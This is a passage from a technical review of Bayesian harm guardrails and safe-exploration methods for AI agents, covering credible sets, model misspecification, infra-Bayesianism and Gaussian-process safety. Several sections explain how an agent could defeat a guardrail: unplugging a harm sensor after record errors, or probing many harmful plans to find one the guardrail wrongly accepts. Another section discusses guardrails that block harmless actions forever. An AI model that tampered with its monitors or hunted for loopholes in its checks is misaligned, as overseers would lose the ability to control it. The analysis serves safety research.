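| Credible set | Highest harm probability in $\mathcal{M}^\alpha_t$ | Few deaths and little reward with $\alpha$ near 0, frequent deaths with $\alpha$ near 1 |

The many deaths under the true theory at $C = 0.1$ came from risk that accumulated over many pulls. If every pull had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of episodes would end that way within 25 steps.

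With $\alpha$ near 1, the credible set contains few theories and the guardrail rarely rejects anything. Up to a point the agent earns more by taking the risks this allows, but at $C = 0.1$ it starts to die so early that it also loses reward. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejects almost everything, even at the higher values of $C$.

The first step shows why. An arm with five features has an average harm probability of about 0.15. But if $\alpha$ is low enough for the theorem, the credible set includes the theory that all ten features increase the reward, under which the same arm explodes 82% of the time. At $C = 0.1$, the guardrail accepts only arms with two features or fewer. About 57% of episodes have no such arm and end before the first pull. At $C = 0.01$, this rises to about 90%.

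When there is an acceptable arm, pulling it can gradually lead the guardrail to accept more arms. Suppose neither of the arm's two features gives reward. After about eight typical pulls, the set no longer includes the theories in which either one does, and the guardrail also accepts an arm with those two features and two others. This is much like Kosoy's expanding safety envelope, but eight pulls is a third of the episode.

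At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the credible set did about as well as the simple average, with less reward and more deaths in some cases and the reverse in others. So the experiment doesn't show that the cautious estimate gives a better balance between reward and safety. The cautious estimate does add a guarantee, but only at values of $\alpha$ where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the credible set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees this with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\mu)$, which is about 90% for $\alpha = 0.0001$. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the formula is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee. For large $\alpha$, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. However, when they looked only at actions with a true harm probability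 of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, so a designer who checked only that rate would be misled about how well the guardrail works.

### Harm and recorded harm

The guardrail learns about harm from records, and an agent might be able to interfere with them. Accurate records can't distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts recorded harm.

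Suppose the agent proposes to unplug the sensor that detects harm. The first theory gives this a harm probability of 0.9, since something bad usually follows, and the second gives it 0, since an unplugged sensor records nothing. If the credible set contains both theories, the guardrail uses 0.9 and rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of the set containing both theories for as long as the records are accurate approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 0. The guardrail could then prevent the first act of tampering, if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

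Errors in the records, like the typing mistakes in the keyboard example, weaken this protection. Suppose the two theories start with equal weight, and someone fails to record an accident. The blank record was certain under the second theory but had only a 2% chance under the first, so the first theory's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. After three such errors its weight is below 0.00001, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.0001$ has dropped it from the set, so the guardrail will now let the agent unplug the sensor.

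The theorem doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee applies to the theory that generates the data. When the records are wrong, that theory is the one about what gets recorded. The bound still holds, but it limits the probability that the records show harm, which the agent can reduce to zero by unplugging the sensor.

### Overcaution

The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to avoid massively overestimating harm. Some simple theories that fit even an enormous dataset will predict harm from harmless actions, and Bengio and colleagues would like to limit how much these theories can hamper the agent.

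The guardrail can reject an action forever, as the example of the lever with the faulty gauge shows. After a good inspection, the probability that the gauge is faulty is still one in seven. Suppose harm means that the reward is 0 forever. If $\alpha$ is below one in seven, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm from pulling as 1 and rejects the pull. This never changes, because an agent that obeys the guardrail never gets the evidence that a pull would provide.

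Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the mentor pulls the lever once and nothing bad happens, the theory with the faulty gauge leaves the set. Ebtekar and Cohen use mentors to limit the losses from caution, but their proof applies to an agent that plans its own actions, and a guardrail does not control what the other system proposes.

Other kinds of guarantee can also lead to overcaution. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies guardrails for AI agents that use software tools. One method, conformal calibration, sets the guardrail's limit using labelled examples and needs no prior over theories. Its guarantee holds with a finite number of examples, but only on average over cases, and the guardrail may have to block everything to meet it.

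Calibration also assumes that the agent's proposals keep coming from the same distribution. Ray points out that an agent may propose different actions once the guardrail starts blocking some, so records of an agent without a guardrail may not show how the two will behave together. The bound for a continuing history doesn't need this assumption, because it covers every action at every step, however the agent chooses its proposals. Unlike calibration, though, it needs a prior that includes the true theory.

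### Errors in the estimate

The theorems assume exact posteriors and an exact maximum. A practical guardrail would have to approximate both, probably with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct for its mistakes.

The maximum is harder to estimate because the guardrail has to search the credible set for the theory with the highest harm probability. If the search misses that theory, the estimate can only be too low. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A complete theory of the agent's situation may also be too large to handle. They hope for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what might go wrong.

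A guardrail's errors are more dangerous when the agent looks for them. Suppose the guardrail wrongly accepts one in a thousand harmful plans. An agent that proposes one harmful plan will almost certainly fail, but an agent that tries a thousand harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues raise this concern about an agent that has learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

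Bengio is more hopeful about computing power, because more of it can bring an approximation closer to the exact posterior without new data. A guardrail might therefore become safer as computers improve, whereas most accounts of AI risk expect danger to grow with capability. More computation wouldn't help with the faulty gauge, though, because the posterior there is already exact.

### The guardrail in Scientist AI

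Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit developing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict events without having goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a guardrail that could examine the actions of other AI systems and block the harmful ones.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for the system's own answers. The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Both probabilities approximate the posterior average rather than the maximum over a credible set.

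A guardrail's decision can depend on whether it uses the average or the credible set. Suppose the three theories in the first example are about releasing an answer, and the probability of harm is 0.01 under all three if the system withholds it. On average, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 15, but under the third theory it multiplies them by nearly 150. A guardrail that allowed the odds to rise by a factor of up to 20 would release the answer if it used the average and withhold it if it used the credible set.

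An average does give some protection against the true theory. The true theory's contribution to it is $w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\, \mu(H \mid h_{<t} a_t)$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mu(H \mid h_{<t} a_t) \;\le\; \frac{\xi(H \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\delta\, w(\mu)}$$

This bound is even weaker than the first bound for a continuing history. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.1$, the average would have to be below about 0.00001 to show that the true risk is below 10%.

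Bengio, Richardson and colleagues don't claim to bound the probability that one action does harm. They measure safety by the posterior, and say that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question. Their main theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to allow serious harm, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them.

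They do address two of the problems with the earlier guardrail. For approximation error, they propose a safety margin. If the system's estimate is usually within 0.02 of the exact posterior and the limit is 0.1, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 0.08. But that accuracy applies to the questions the system normally gets. They acknowledge that it may be overconfident on rare questions, which are the ones an agent searching for loopholes would look for. Their safety argument doesn't cover deliberate attacks of this kind.

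Small risks also add up. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that many answers, each acceptable alone, could together do serious harm, and they suggest a risk budget for the whole period of use. Each answer released would use up part of the budget, and the guardrail would become stricter as the budget ran out. They leave its design to future work. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, and say that a guardrail for actions needs a safe default.

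## When the true environment is not in the class

A guardrail can reject a harmful action only if some theory in its class predicts the harm. The theorem behind the harm bound guarantees such a theory by assuming realizability, which means that the true environment $\mu$ is in the class and has positive prior weight. The limit on prediction errors, the merging of opinions, the precedent theorem and the Bayesian results on mentors all assume this too. Plaut and colleagues' agent has no beliefs about environments, but its mentor's policy must belong to a known class, which is a similar assumption. If $w(\mu) = 0$, the limit on total prediction error, $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, is infinite, and no positive $\alpha$ is small enough for the harm bound to apply.

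### The closest candidate

Without the truth to settle on, belief tends to settle on whatever is closest to it. For independent observations, the relevant distance is the relative entropy

$$D(\mu \,\|\, \nu) = \sum_x \mu(x) \ln \frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

Each observation adds, on average, $D(\mu\|\nu') - D(\mu\|\nu)$ to the log odds of $\nu$ against $\nu'$. In a finite list of candidates, the one with the lowest relative entropy therefore ends up with all the weight. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence theorem for independent data can be adapted in this way when the true theory is missing. Jewson (2026) adds in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data usually corrects a bad prior but not a bad model.

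The candidate closest to the true environment can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a machine can make a good part, make a faulty part or start a fire, and a guardrail has two candidate environments, neither of them true.

| | Good part | Faulty part | Fire | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Candidate A | 0.7 | 0.29999 | 0.00001 | 0.0036 |
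| Candidate B | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.0216 |

Measured by relative entropy, candidate A is closer to the truth than candidate B, even though A underestimates fires by a factor of 100 and B is exactly right about them. Relative entropy weights each error by how often the outcome occurs, and parts are much more common than fires.

Suppose the guardrail starts with equal weights, learns from records of operators using the machine, and rejects any action with more than a 0.0005 chance of fire. At first it stops an agent from running the machine, because the chance of fire under B is 0.001. But with $\alpha = 0.0001$, B typically drops out of the credible set after about 500 records. The guardrail then estimates the risk at 0.00001 and lets the agent run the machine, although the real risk is 0.001, twice the limit. Over 10,000 uses there will be about ten fires.

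The records may well include a fire, which multiplies the odds in favour of B by 100. But about 200 records without a fire cancel this out, and there is only one fire per 1,000 uses. If A had given fires a probability of exactly zero, the first fire would have eliminated it, but that fire could also have burned down the factory.

Jewson reviews several repairs. One is to raise each candidate's probability for the data to a power below 1, so that beliefs change more slowly. With a power of 0.1, B would last for about 5,000 records instead of 500, but A would still win. Another is to score candidates on something other than the probability they gave to all the data. If the guardrail scored them only on whether there was a fire, B would win, and A's weight would typically fall below one in 10,000 after about 2,500 records. But the designer would have to know in advance to watch for fires.

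### A case where more data made things worse

Belief doesn't always settle on the closest candidate, at least in richer classes. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found this failure in an ordinary problem, fitting a curve to points.

A fair coin toss determined how each point was generated. After heads, the point's horizontal position was random between −1 and 1, and its height was zero plus random noise. After tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The candidates were polynomial curves, up to degree 50 in one experiment, and each assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. That assumption was false because the points generated after tails had no noise. But the class contained the flat line at height zero, which was the closest candidate in relative entropy and also gave the best predictions of height. The prior gave substantial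 weight to the simplest model, which contains this line.

The posterior favoured complicated curves that predicted badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right line and would be expected to help. In the experiments with this kind of data, it moved to more and more complex models as the sample grew. Without the points at (0, 0), ordinary Bayesian inference did very well. In a related method with a single large model, the posterior eventually converged on the right answer, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed.

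Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to the difference between a mixture and its members. The mixture of complicated curves gave the data a higher probability than the best single curve did, so it did well by the standard Bayes' rule uses, but it was bad at predicting the height, which was the task people cared about. Their repair, SafeBayes, uses the data to choose the power to which it raises the probabilities. In the polynomial example it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. They say that whether this happens with real data needs further study. An agent that plans with individual candidates is particularly at risk, because the candidates with the most weight may all describe its environment poorly.

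### Environments that contain other learners

A designer may struggle to choose a class large enough to avoid these problems, partly because the environment may contain other agents as complex as the learner.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use two players, Alice and Bob, to explain the difficulty. Each assumes that the other's strategy is in some class, but a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not be in it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob may need one outside it to do well against her, and then Alice's assumption about Bob is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains strategies that do well against everything in it.

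*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, gives a small class of policies that solves the problem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The class contains every policy of the form "cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". A Bayes-optimal player with beliefs over these policies cooperates until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defects forever, so its own policy is also in the class. If the class is enlarged to include tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response to the class is no longer in it.

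The general solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$. For example, a program could query which of 0 and 1 it is more likely to output and then output the other. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs each number half the time and the answers are consistent. The class of environments that programs with this oracle can simulate includes every computable environment, as well as environments containing agents that are Bayes-optimal for that same class. A program can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, but it can't determine how close the approximation is.

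In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper did not fully solve the problem as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed it in 1993, for Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They prove that such players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. When the players don't know the game, the convergence result needs asymptotically optimal agents, such as those using Thompson sampling. These agents try everything and fall into traps, so they aren't safe even when the true environment is in the class.

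Kosoy and Pathak describe the problem as open for a general and natural class, despite the progress with reflective oracles. The disagreement may be about what counts as natural, since the oracle solution assumes unlimited computation, whereas a real learner can't simulate several others of its own size.

### An agent inside its environment

AIXI acts on its environment from outside, which a physical machine can't do. The most obvious change is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as one sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this agent, called joint AIXI. Its actions are harder to compute than any candidate in its class, so no candidate generates the whole sequence, and realizability fails.

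They show that this can matter even in an environment where each observation simply repeats the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives the correct observation keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, no matter how long the pattern has held. Ordinary AIXI learns the pattern because it doesn't try to explain the actions. Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions to add up to 1 fixes the problem in deterministic environments, but it is not known whether this also works in environments with randomness.

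An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that it would fail in practice. They favour a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. This version's class includes the agent itself, so its problem is realizable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* similarly proves that agents that are part of the universe they predict can predict themselves and each other consistently, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter caution that the oracle version still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

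### The circularity objection

If realizability can fail, a designer who relies on a safety theorem should check that it holds. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that this check is as hard as the original problem. To know that the harm bound applies, the designer must know that some theory in the guardrail's class correctly models every detail of the world relevant to harm. Someone who could establish that for a system used in many different settings would already have solved most of the safety problem and would hardly need the theorem. The essay presents this as a description of the remaining work, not as a refutation.

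The objection is strongest when a person builds the class by hand. For example, a designer has to find every trap in a maze to know that a map shows them all. The objection is weaker for very large classes, because the designer needs to know only that the class contains the true environment, not which candidate it is. Leike's argument that physics is probably computable would be enough to show this for the semicomputable class, without anyone having to list the dangers.

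But then the true environment may have almost no weight. If its shortest program is 1,000 bits long, its Solomonoff weight is about $10^{-301}$, and a guardrail with a 1% chance of failure needs an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-303}$. With an $\alpha$ that small, the guardrail would have to account for nearly every theory anyone could write down. So the designer chooses between a small class that may leave out the true environment and a huge one that makes the guarantee useless in practice.

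Another reply is that an approximately correct candidate might be good enough. For prediction this is true. If the class contains a candidate $\nu$ whose relative entropy from the truth is at most $d$ at each step, dominance gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\!\left[\, \sum_x \big(\mu_t(x) - \xi_t(x)\big)^2 \right] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\nu)} + n\,d$$

so the average error per step ends up at most about $d$. In the factory, however, $d$ is 0.0036 for candidate A, and its mistake about fires adds only about 0.000002 to the squared error per step. A bound on average error can't detect a mistake that small.

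A safety guarantee needs a candidate that is accurate in the states where harm can occur. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) raise a similar problem with regret bounds that get gradually worse the further the true environment is from the class. These bounds typically require a good approximation in every state, but realistic approximations are often good only in particular regions. To rely on such a bound, one would have to know that the approximation holds in the dangerous states too, so the circularity objection applies again.

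The precedent theorem depends less on the true environment being in the class. Its proof uses that assumption only to ensure that some candidate keeps enough weight. Suppose the leading candidate is false but has a weight above $(1-\beta)/c_E$, where $c_E$ is now the ratio of its look-alike's prior weight to its own. The look-alike then has a weight above $1-\beta$, so it is in the pessimistic agent's set and the agent still won't cause $E$ by its own choice. With $\beta = 1 - 10^{-10}$ and an event that takes 20 bits to describe, any candidate with more than about one ten-thousandth of the weight meets this condition. The agent can check this from its own beliefs, without knowing whether the true environment is in the class.

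This doesn't help with the factory, because running the machine has many precedents. It could also fail if belief spreads more and more thinly over complicated candidates, and without realizability the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

With the bounds from partial theories that Bengio and colleagues hope for, the prior wouldn't have to give weight to a single correct model of everything. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is the most worked-out theory of this kind. A hypothesis in it is a set $B$ of environments. It says that the true environment is somewhere in $B$ and leaves everything else open, without assigning probabilities to the members. If the agent accepts $B$, it chooses the policy with the best worst case:

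$$G(B) = \max_\pi \min_{\nu \in B} V^\pi_\nu$$

For the factory, a hypothesis might be "at least 60% of uses make a good part and at most 0.2% start a fire". The true environment satisfies this, although it matches neither candidate A nor candidate B. If a good part gives a reward of 1 and anything else gives 0, running the machine guarantees an average reward of at least 0.6. The probabilities may change from one use to the next, even in response to what the agent does, as long as they stay within the limits.

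Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour is harder to predict and may depend on how the robot has treated them. A hypothesis can be vague about how people will behave and still make precise predictions about the objects.

The pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but each of its candidates is a complete description of an environment. Here the agent considers the worst case within each hypothesis and has to learn which hypotheses are true. Realizability becomes the much weaker requirement that at least one hypothesis in the class is true.

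The guarantee is weaker too. Over $T$ rounds, regret is the difference between the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees and the reward the agent gets:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = T\, G(B) - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

with $G(B)$ now measured per round. An agent that averages 0.6 in the factory has no regret under the example hypothesis, even if another action would have paid 0.9. A more precise hypothesis would demand more of the agent, but would also be more likely to be false.

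### Regret bounds and what they cost

Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for two kinds of problem. One is the robust linear bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action and linear equations define each hypothesis. The other consists of robust MDPs played in episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. After $T$ episodes, up to logarithms, the regret is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\, T}$$

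The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Even with the newer bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, a problem with 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions needs 400,000 episodes before the bound is better than the trivial one, and four billion before it limits the average loss to 1% of the highest guaranteed reward.

These bounds don't account for computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case of the robust linear bandit that a learner can handle in polynomial time, with regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do better than $\sqrt{T}$ in this case. The learner doesn't need to learn the whole true hypothesis, because it can ignore possibilities that the environment never uses. But several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so fast algorithms for realistic environments seem unlikely soon.

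In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent and tested it on two slot machines, one of which paid more often. In risky worlds, that machine also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

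| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table maximize expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and far better than the one with a bad prior, but it gave up a lot of reward when the world was nearly always safe. However, the experiment tests a bad prior, not a class that omits the true environment, because every agent's class included risky worlds. A pessimistic agent with $\beta$ above 0.99 would also have started out cautious, even with the bad prior.

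### Imprecise hypotheses and traps

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps. An ordinary environment is a hypothesis with one member, so a class can still contain both heaven-or-hell environments, and no policy has low regret in both.

The regret bounds avoid the problem because they cover settings without traps. A bad pull on a slot machine does no lasting harm, and every episode ends with a fresh start. The agents also have to explore. One of Kosoy and Pathak's learners tries any action for which its current guesses allow no possible outcome, to find out more. If there is no such action, it chooses the one with the best worst case according to those guesses, which are deliberately optimistic. It plays each choice for a block of rounds, about 10,000 if there are a million in total. This is a sensible way to learn about a slot machine, but it is dangerous when an action might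 be a trap.

A designer can make the agent careful by putting the doubtful environments into one hypothesis. In the example of the lever whose gauge may be faulty, every policy has a regret of at least 0.25 under one of the hypotheses if "the lever is good" and "the gauge is faulty" are separate. If they are members of a single hypothesis, the best guaranteed value is 0.5, which the agent gets with zero regret by playing safe forever.

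The lever may still be good, in which case the agent misses half the reward it could have had. Its regret is zero only because it is measured against a lower standard. The designer also had to decide to group these two environments, and would have had no reason to do so without having thought of a faulty gauge.

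## Approximations that can be computed

Most of the agents described so far need a posterior that no computer can calculate for a rich class. There are about $10^{30}$ programs exactly 100 bits long. A computer that ran $10^{18}$ of them every second would need about 40,000 years to update their weights after one observation. The precedent theorem also relies on the class containing look-alikes. If an event takes 20 bits to describe, its look-alikes are about 20 bits longer than the originals, so a class that includes them has about a million times as many programs.

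A practical agent has to replace the exact posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute, and its caution depends on which uncertainties the approximation keeps. The crudest approximation keeps a single candidate environment. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent that acts as if the simplest plausible environment were true until an observation refutes it. If the lever is good in that environment, the agent pulls it, because it ignores the candidates in which the lever is bad.

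### Sampling possible futures

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. They replaced the class of all programs with one that takes little compute to average over. Their agent encodes its history as bits, and each candidate is a binary tree that predicts the next bit from at most $D$ earlier ones. With $D = 10$ there are about $10^{181}$ trees. Context tree weighting computes the exact average over all of them while updating only 11 nodes for each new bit.

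Each node $n$ stands for a particular run of recent bits and counts the zeros and ones that have followed it. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it estimates the chance of another one as $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. Let $P_n$ be the probability that these estimates gave to everything that has followed the run. The average over trees is then

$$\bar P_n = \tfrac12 P_n + \tfrac12\, \bar P_{n0}\, \bar P_{n1}$$

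where $n0$ and $n1$ extend the run by one earlier bit. The term $P_n$ covers trees that stop at this node, and the product covers trees that look further back. At the maximum depth, only $P_n$ remains.

This class leaves out many dangers. No tree in it can represent an environment where the thousandth email ends all reward, because no tree uses that much history. The trees also give the agent little reason to expect ruin from an action it has never taken. Trees that don't condition on the action predict the outcomes that familiar actions led to, and trees that do condition on it give each bit of the outcome an equal chance of being 0 or 1.

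To plan, the agent simulates possible futures and stores them in a search tree. Each simulation follows the tree, favouring actions that have earned high rewards or have rarely been tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a node and takes random actions up to the horizon. It then updates the average reward of every action along the way. These averages approach the exact values as the number of simulations grows without limit.

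Before then, the random actions can make the agent reckless. For the lever with $p = 0.6$, the best plan is to inspect, which is worth 0.63. If the search has gone only one step deep, every simulation continues with random choices among the three actions, so the simulated agent will probably soon pull the lever whatever it does first. Inspecting then appears to be worth 0.34, playing safe 0.39 and pulling 0.40, so the agent pulls. A deeper search would take into account that the agent can use the result of the inspection. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the policy used to continue the simulations matters a lot when time is short.

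*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* presents Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning, which draws one candidate environment from the posterior at the start of each simulation and keeps it to the end. This saves time because the search doesn't have to update the posterior at every simulated step. The plan can depend only on what the agent would have observed, not on which candidate the simulation drew, so the search still correctly accounts for the value of information.

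Sampling can miss rare disasters. Suppose a lever gives 1 forever with probability 0.999 and −1,000 forever with probability 0.001, while a safe action gives 0.5. Pulling the lever has an expected value of about zero, so the agent should choose the safe action. But if the agent simulates 500 pulls, there is a 61% chance that none of them produces the disaster, and it would then value the pull at 1. The precedent theorem can depend on look-alikes with a weight of about $10^{-10}$, which would appear once in ten billion simulations on average.

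In 2021, Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes made Bayes-adaptive planning risk-averse by maximising the average return over only the worst share of outcomes. This gives rare disasters more weight, but a search that samples outcomes must still sample those disasters to account for them.

### Ensembles of learned models

Robot designers usually train neural networks to model the environment. An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data but with different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree in situations like those in the data and differ in others, so a designer can use the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

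Around 2020, this idea became popular in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything itself. *UNIQ* (2026) describes two of the methods. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the disagreement $u(s,a)$ about state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

MOReL instead applies a very large penalty whenever a simulated agent reaches a situation the networks strongly disagree about. The penalty makes unfamiliar situations ruinous, as a look-alike environment does, but only when the networks disagree about them.

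*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) comes closer to a Bayesian posterior. Its agent keeps a pool of 100 separately trained networks and a probability for each, starting from a prior that can be uniform. But the pool can't represent a danger that none of its networks predicts. Suppose the data come from agents that always chose the safe action and got 0.5. Every network may then predict that pulling the lever also gives about 0.5, because nothing in the data suggests otherwise. In that case the disagreement and the penalty are both close to zero, and the agent treats the pull as well understood.

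### Keeping every plausible model safe

A Gaussian process is another way to learn a model from data. It gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near the data and returns to its starting value far away, so the model stays uncertain about distant states. The distance at which this happens depends on the kernel, a function the designer chooses to specify how similar two situations are. A confidence set contains every environment that stays within a certain number of standard deviations of the predictions.

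*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set for safe exploration. The agent acts in episodes of fixed length and receives both a reward and a cost, such as the energy lost in a collision. Its expected total cost in each episode must stay below a limit $d$.

Finding the worst environment in the whole confidence set is too hard, so the agent draws $n$ candidate environments $\nu^1, \dots, \nu^n$ at the start. Before each episode it adjusts them to fit inside all the confidence sets so far. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward under the average prediction $\bar\nu$ that meets two conditions:

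$$\max_\pi R_{\bar\nu}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\nu^i}(\pi) \le d - \Delta \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad U(\pi) \ge u$$

Here $R$ is the expected total reward, $J$ the expected total cost, and $\Delta$ a safety margin. $U$ is the total uncertainty the agent expects to encounter along its path. The last condition therefore makes the agent explore, but only if it wouldn't learn enough by following the most rewarding policy. After the episode, the agent updates the Gaussian process. It stops exploring when no policy meets both conditions.

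The safety proof resembles the proof of the harm bound. With enough samples, at least one candidate is probably close to the true environment $\mu$ in every state. The margin $\Delta$ is large enough to cover the remaining difference in cost, so for that candidate

$$J_\mu(\pi) \le J_{\nu^i}(\pi) + \Delta \le d$$

With probability at least $1-2\delta$, this holds in every episode. The proof requires a sampled candidate that is accurate everywhere, including in dangerous states, but the true environment need not be among the samples.

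The designer also has to assume that the noise is Gaussian and that the true environment differs from a known initial model by a limited amount, as measured by the kernel. The designer must further assume that at least one policy is safe in every environment the initial model allows. Vignola and colleagues say that no policy can be certified safe without prior knowledge.

If each sample has a chance $q$ of being close enough, the agent needs at least $\ln \delta / \ln(1-q)$ samples. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $q = 10^{-6}$, that is about three million. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments, which would be enough only if $q$ were at least about 9.5%. The theorem therefore explains why the method can work but may not apply to the agents they ran.

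They tested it on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. The costs were the pendulum's speed and the cart's distance from the centre. The table gives averages over five runs. Rewards are negative because they measure how far the system is from its target.

| Task | How the agent draws its samples | Final reward | Largest cost above the limit |
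|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Once, at the start | −190.3 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Again before each episode | −195.6 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Separately at each simulated step | −185.5 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | Once, at the start | −274.8 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | Again before each episode | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| Cart and pole | Separately at each simulated step | −274.8 | 0 |

The theorem covers samples drawn once, at the start. An agent that applied the cost limit only to the average prediction exceeded that limit in both tasks, so accounting for uncertainty made a difference.

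Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so for harder tasks Vignola and colleagues used an ensemble of five neural networks, which has no guarantee. In five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, the method stayed within the cost limit in every episode across 25 runs per task, and it earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres. Starting from 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving, the car improved its reward over 75 episodes and stayed within its cost limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres.

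*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines pessimism about cost with optimism about the benefits of exploration. Its agent, SOOPER, has a trusted policy that acts as a mentor. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the trusted policy. If the total reaches the limit, the trusted policy acts instead. SOOPER trains in its learned model with a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and the simulation ends wherever the trusted policy would take over. This gives the agent an incentive to find better policies that don't trigger the takeover.

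SOOPER kept within the cost limit in all of its tasks and roughly doubled the trusted policy's reward on the real race car. Takeovers became rarer as the agent learned in two simulated tasks where Wendl and colleagues counted them, as requests to a mentor should. By contrast, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an optimistic estimate of cost during exploration. That helps an agent that is too cautious, but it makes the agent optimistic about the safety of unknown actions as well as their reward.

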